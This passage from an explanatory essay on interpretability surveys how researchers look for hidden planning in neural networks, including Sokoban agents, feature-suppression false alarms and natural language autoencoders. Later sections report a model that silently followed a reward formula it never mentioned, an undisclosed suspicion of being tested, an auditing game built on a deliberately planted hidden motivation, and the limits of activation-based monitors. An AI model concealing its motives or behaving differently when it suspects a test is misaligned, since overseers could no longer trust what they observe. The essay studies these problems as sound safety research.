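| Learning which lever pays | Theory and behaviour: scores rose while the weights were frozen | Mikulik and colleagues, in newly trained networks | 4 years (2016 to 2020) |
| Planning in Sokoban | Behaviour: extra time helped | Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues, in newly trained copies | 6 years (2019 to 2025) |
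| Clock arithmetic by rotation | Inspection: waves in the activations | Nanda and colleagues, who had trained the network | None (same study) |
| Look-ahead in Leela | Theory: strong play seemed to need it | Jenner and colleagues, from outside the Leela project | Unclear |
| Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inspection: the researchers had expected improvisation | Anthropic, which had trained the model | Found after release |

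Most of these researchers already had a reason to look for the kind of algorithm they found. Researchers found the rotation method quickly because they had trained the network in order to study how it worked. Builders who train a network to do a job may not plan to study it.

The Sokoban case took longest, although the network is tiny and its designers had hoped it would plan. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress at FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso says the network did better when given extra time, which convinced him that it had some step-by-step way of improving its actions. He expected to find candidate plans inside it, each with an evaluation that a probe could detect. FAR.AI's 2024 study looked for a single value of this kind and missed the competing routes that several of the same researchers found a year later.

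So part of the delay came from researchers looking for the wrong thing, and much of the rest probably came from how few were looking. The competition between routes appeared so early in training that anyone who watched only the solve rate would have been training a planner almost from the start without knowing it.

### What a search can miss

Researchers can only probe a network for concepts they have thought of. If a team had probed the Sokoban network only for the move it would make two steps later, and not for a direction at each square, they might have reported that the network had no plan.

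A network may also store the right concept in an unexpected format. In one attempt to detect planning, experimenters trained a decoder to redraw the current state of a game from a network's early activations. They then applied it to later activations, hoping to find future states there in the same format. They first tested a network trained to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The decoder recovered the intermediate steps quite well, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93. On an AlphaZero-style chess network, it mostly drew the current position with pieces added or removed at random, though some layers inconsistently gave legal queen moves. The experimenters couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the network wasn't searching, and they suspected that a network would plan in more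 abstract terms than complete boards.

Tools also cover only part of what a network does. The lens that revealed Claude's store of intermediate results did not show how the model counts characters in a line. The part a tool leaves out could matter a great deal even if it is as small as the one crucial connection in Leela's attention head L12H12.

### Foraging agents

Behaviour may not reveal an algorithm either, because an agent can do equally well with or without it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with methods neuroscientists use on animals. They adapted Craftax into a survival game on a 96 × 96 grid, of which the agent sees only a 9 × 11 area at a time. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food runs out in places where the agent has eaten recently, and after each death the agent starts again in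 a new arena. They trained the agent, a recurrent network with 512 units, by model-free reinforcement learning.

The researchers could tell from the scores that the agent survived, but not how. When they divided long recordings of its movements into phases, they found that it first made loops out from its starting point and back, each in a new direction. Later it mostly went straight to places where it had found food. They also modelled its choice of place 50 steps before each meal, and found that it preferred places it had visited recently, where it had seen more cows (its food) and met fewer predators. In a later summary with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they hadn't expected the looping exploration and discovered it only by analysing tens of thousands of steps.

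An agent walking towards food might have planned the route, or it might be deciding at each step from memory or following a simple rule. To look for a plan, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the agent's later position from its hidden state. They trained the probes on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. For 50 to 100 steps ahead, the predictions beat a baseline calculated from how far the agent usually moves.

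These probes read positions relative to the starting point. Probes for positions relative to the agent itself did no better than chance, so researchers who had tried only those coordinates would have missed the signal.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this implicit planning, but the evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. They had also trained the agent to report its current position relative to the start, and without that training the probes no longer beat the baseline. The training didn't cover future positions, so it may have helped the agent plan or made an existing plan easier to read. But it may only have made the current position easier to read, which would itself help the probes predict where the agent will be next. An agent at the edge of the arena, for example, can only move along it or inwards. A stricter baseline would predict later positions from the agent's current position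 and recent path.

The main experiments also involve only reading the hidden state, whereas the three-step test for planning in Sokoban included changing the plan and checking that the agent took the new route.

### False alarms

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how easily researchers can mistake an active feature for a cause. When a language model answers a question about the colour of grass, two of its features for "green" are active. Both respond to text about green and favour words related to green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

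The second feature was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the feature had a use, but not in the answer about grass.

To find out whether the usual descriptions of features could have predicted this, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored it by

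(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. With examples of the text that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature favoured improved this to 0.446, so the usual descriptions were barely more useful than guessing. When Opus also received a list of the later features that each one influenced, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

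A feature that seems to represent a future move can mislead researchers in the same way, and they can't intervene on every feature in a large model.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder lets researchers read an activation without choosing a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these tools from copies of the Claude model they wanted to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured by

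1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model was reading, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out 20 to 40 percent of the variation.

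A description can score well on this measure without being true. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly, so there is little sign that the two copies developed a private code. False statements are a bigger problem. One description of the carrot couplet includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for statements about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing.

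They therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. In the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. One new line ended in "a ferocious mouse". But the edit might only have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whether or not it had planned the line.

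A second experiment largely avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than with random steering. The edit added no numbers to the descriptions, so this is good evidence that the model was using the reward formula.

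Natural language autoencoders can also pick up suspicions that a model doesn't express. Anthropic reports that when researchers checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations suggested that it suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases, though it never said so. In ordinary conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent. This matters for detection because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would elsewhere.

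The tool is less suited to finding a search. Each of the autoencoders tested reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it might show the candidates present at that point but not how the model produced or compared them. It also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long text takes too much computation.

### Finding what someone has planted

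Researchers can measure how well a detection tool works if they know what there is to find. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden motivation, and an auditor who hasn't been told the motivation tries to identify it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had prepared for earlier research. A single motivation explained dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditors were AI agents, and they won if they identified that motivation.

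In earlier rounds, some tools had helped auditors win by leading them to the training data that planted the motivation. The new test withheld that data. Auditors with natural language autoencoders won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools, so even the more successful group usually failed.

Even a much higher success rate would be weak evidence that builders would notice an algorithm that developed by itself. The auditors knew there was something to find, and the planted motivation produced plenty of strange behaviour that pointed to it. A search that improves a model's answers might produce no strange behaviour, and it might share parts with the rest of the network because they developed together. Garriga-Alonso similarly found it very easy to work out how toy networks with built-in rewards planned, but came to think the networks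 were unrealistic. The auditors were also looking for a motivation, which they could have identified without learning anything about how the model chose its actions.

Natural language autoencoders have helped explain at least one problem that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers knew to investigate because the answers were obviously wrong.

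### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work, by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the need for other ways to monitor models has grown. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

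Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and his colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

These priorities should make some hidden algorithms easier to catch than others. A monitor might flag a plan to conceal a forbidden action even if nobody knows how the model produced it. But if a search has so far produced only acceptable plans, the monitor would have nothing to flag. Researchers are also less likely to come across that search if fewer of them are trying to explain whole networks.

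Some researchers think fuller explanations are within reach. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known evidence that networks are tangled, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, is among those unconvinced. He estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings are understood, according to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026).

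Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing what each part responds to doesn't explain how the parts work together. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled most of the Sokoban network's channels, but nobody knows what determines when the network switches from pushing one box to pushing another.

### The searches that found nothing

The known cases don't show how common hidden algorithms are, because researchers choose networks and tasks where they expect to find one, such as Sokoban or filtered chess puzzles.

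Researchers also seldom publish failed attempts to find these algorithms. Suppose 20 teams each look for planning in a different network and four find it. If those four publish and only one of the other 16 does, readers will see four successes in five attempts, although the real rate was one in five. A few negative results have appeared, including those on the AlphaZero-style network and the Craftax agent, but nobody knows how many more are unpublished. The limits of current tools create the opposite bias, since an algorithm they can't detect is counted as a failure or goes unrecorded.

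To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a varied sample of networks before looking inside any of them, apply the same tests to each, and publish every result. They would also need to know how often those tests miss a planner. The closest thing so far is the four extra Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, but those all had the same design and played the same game.
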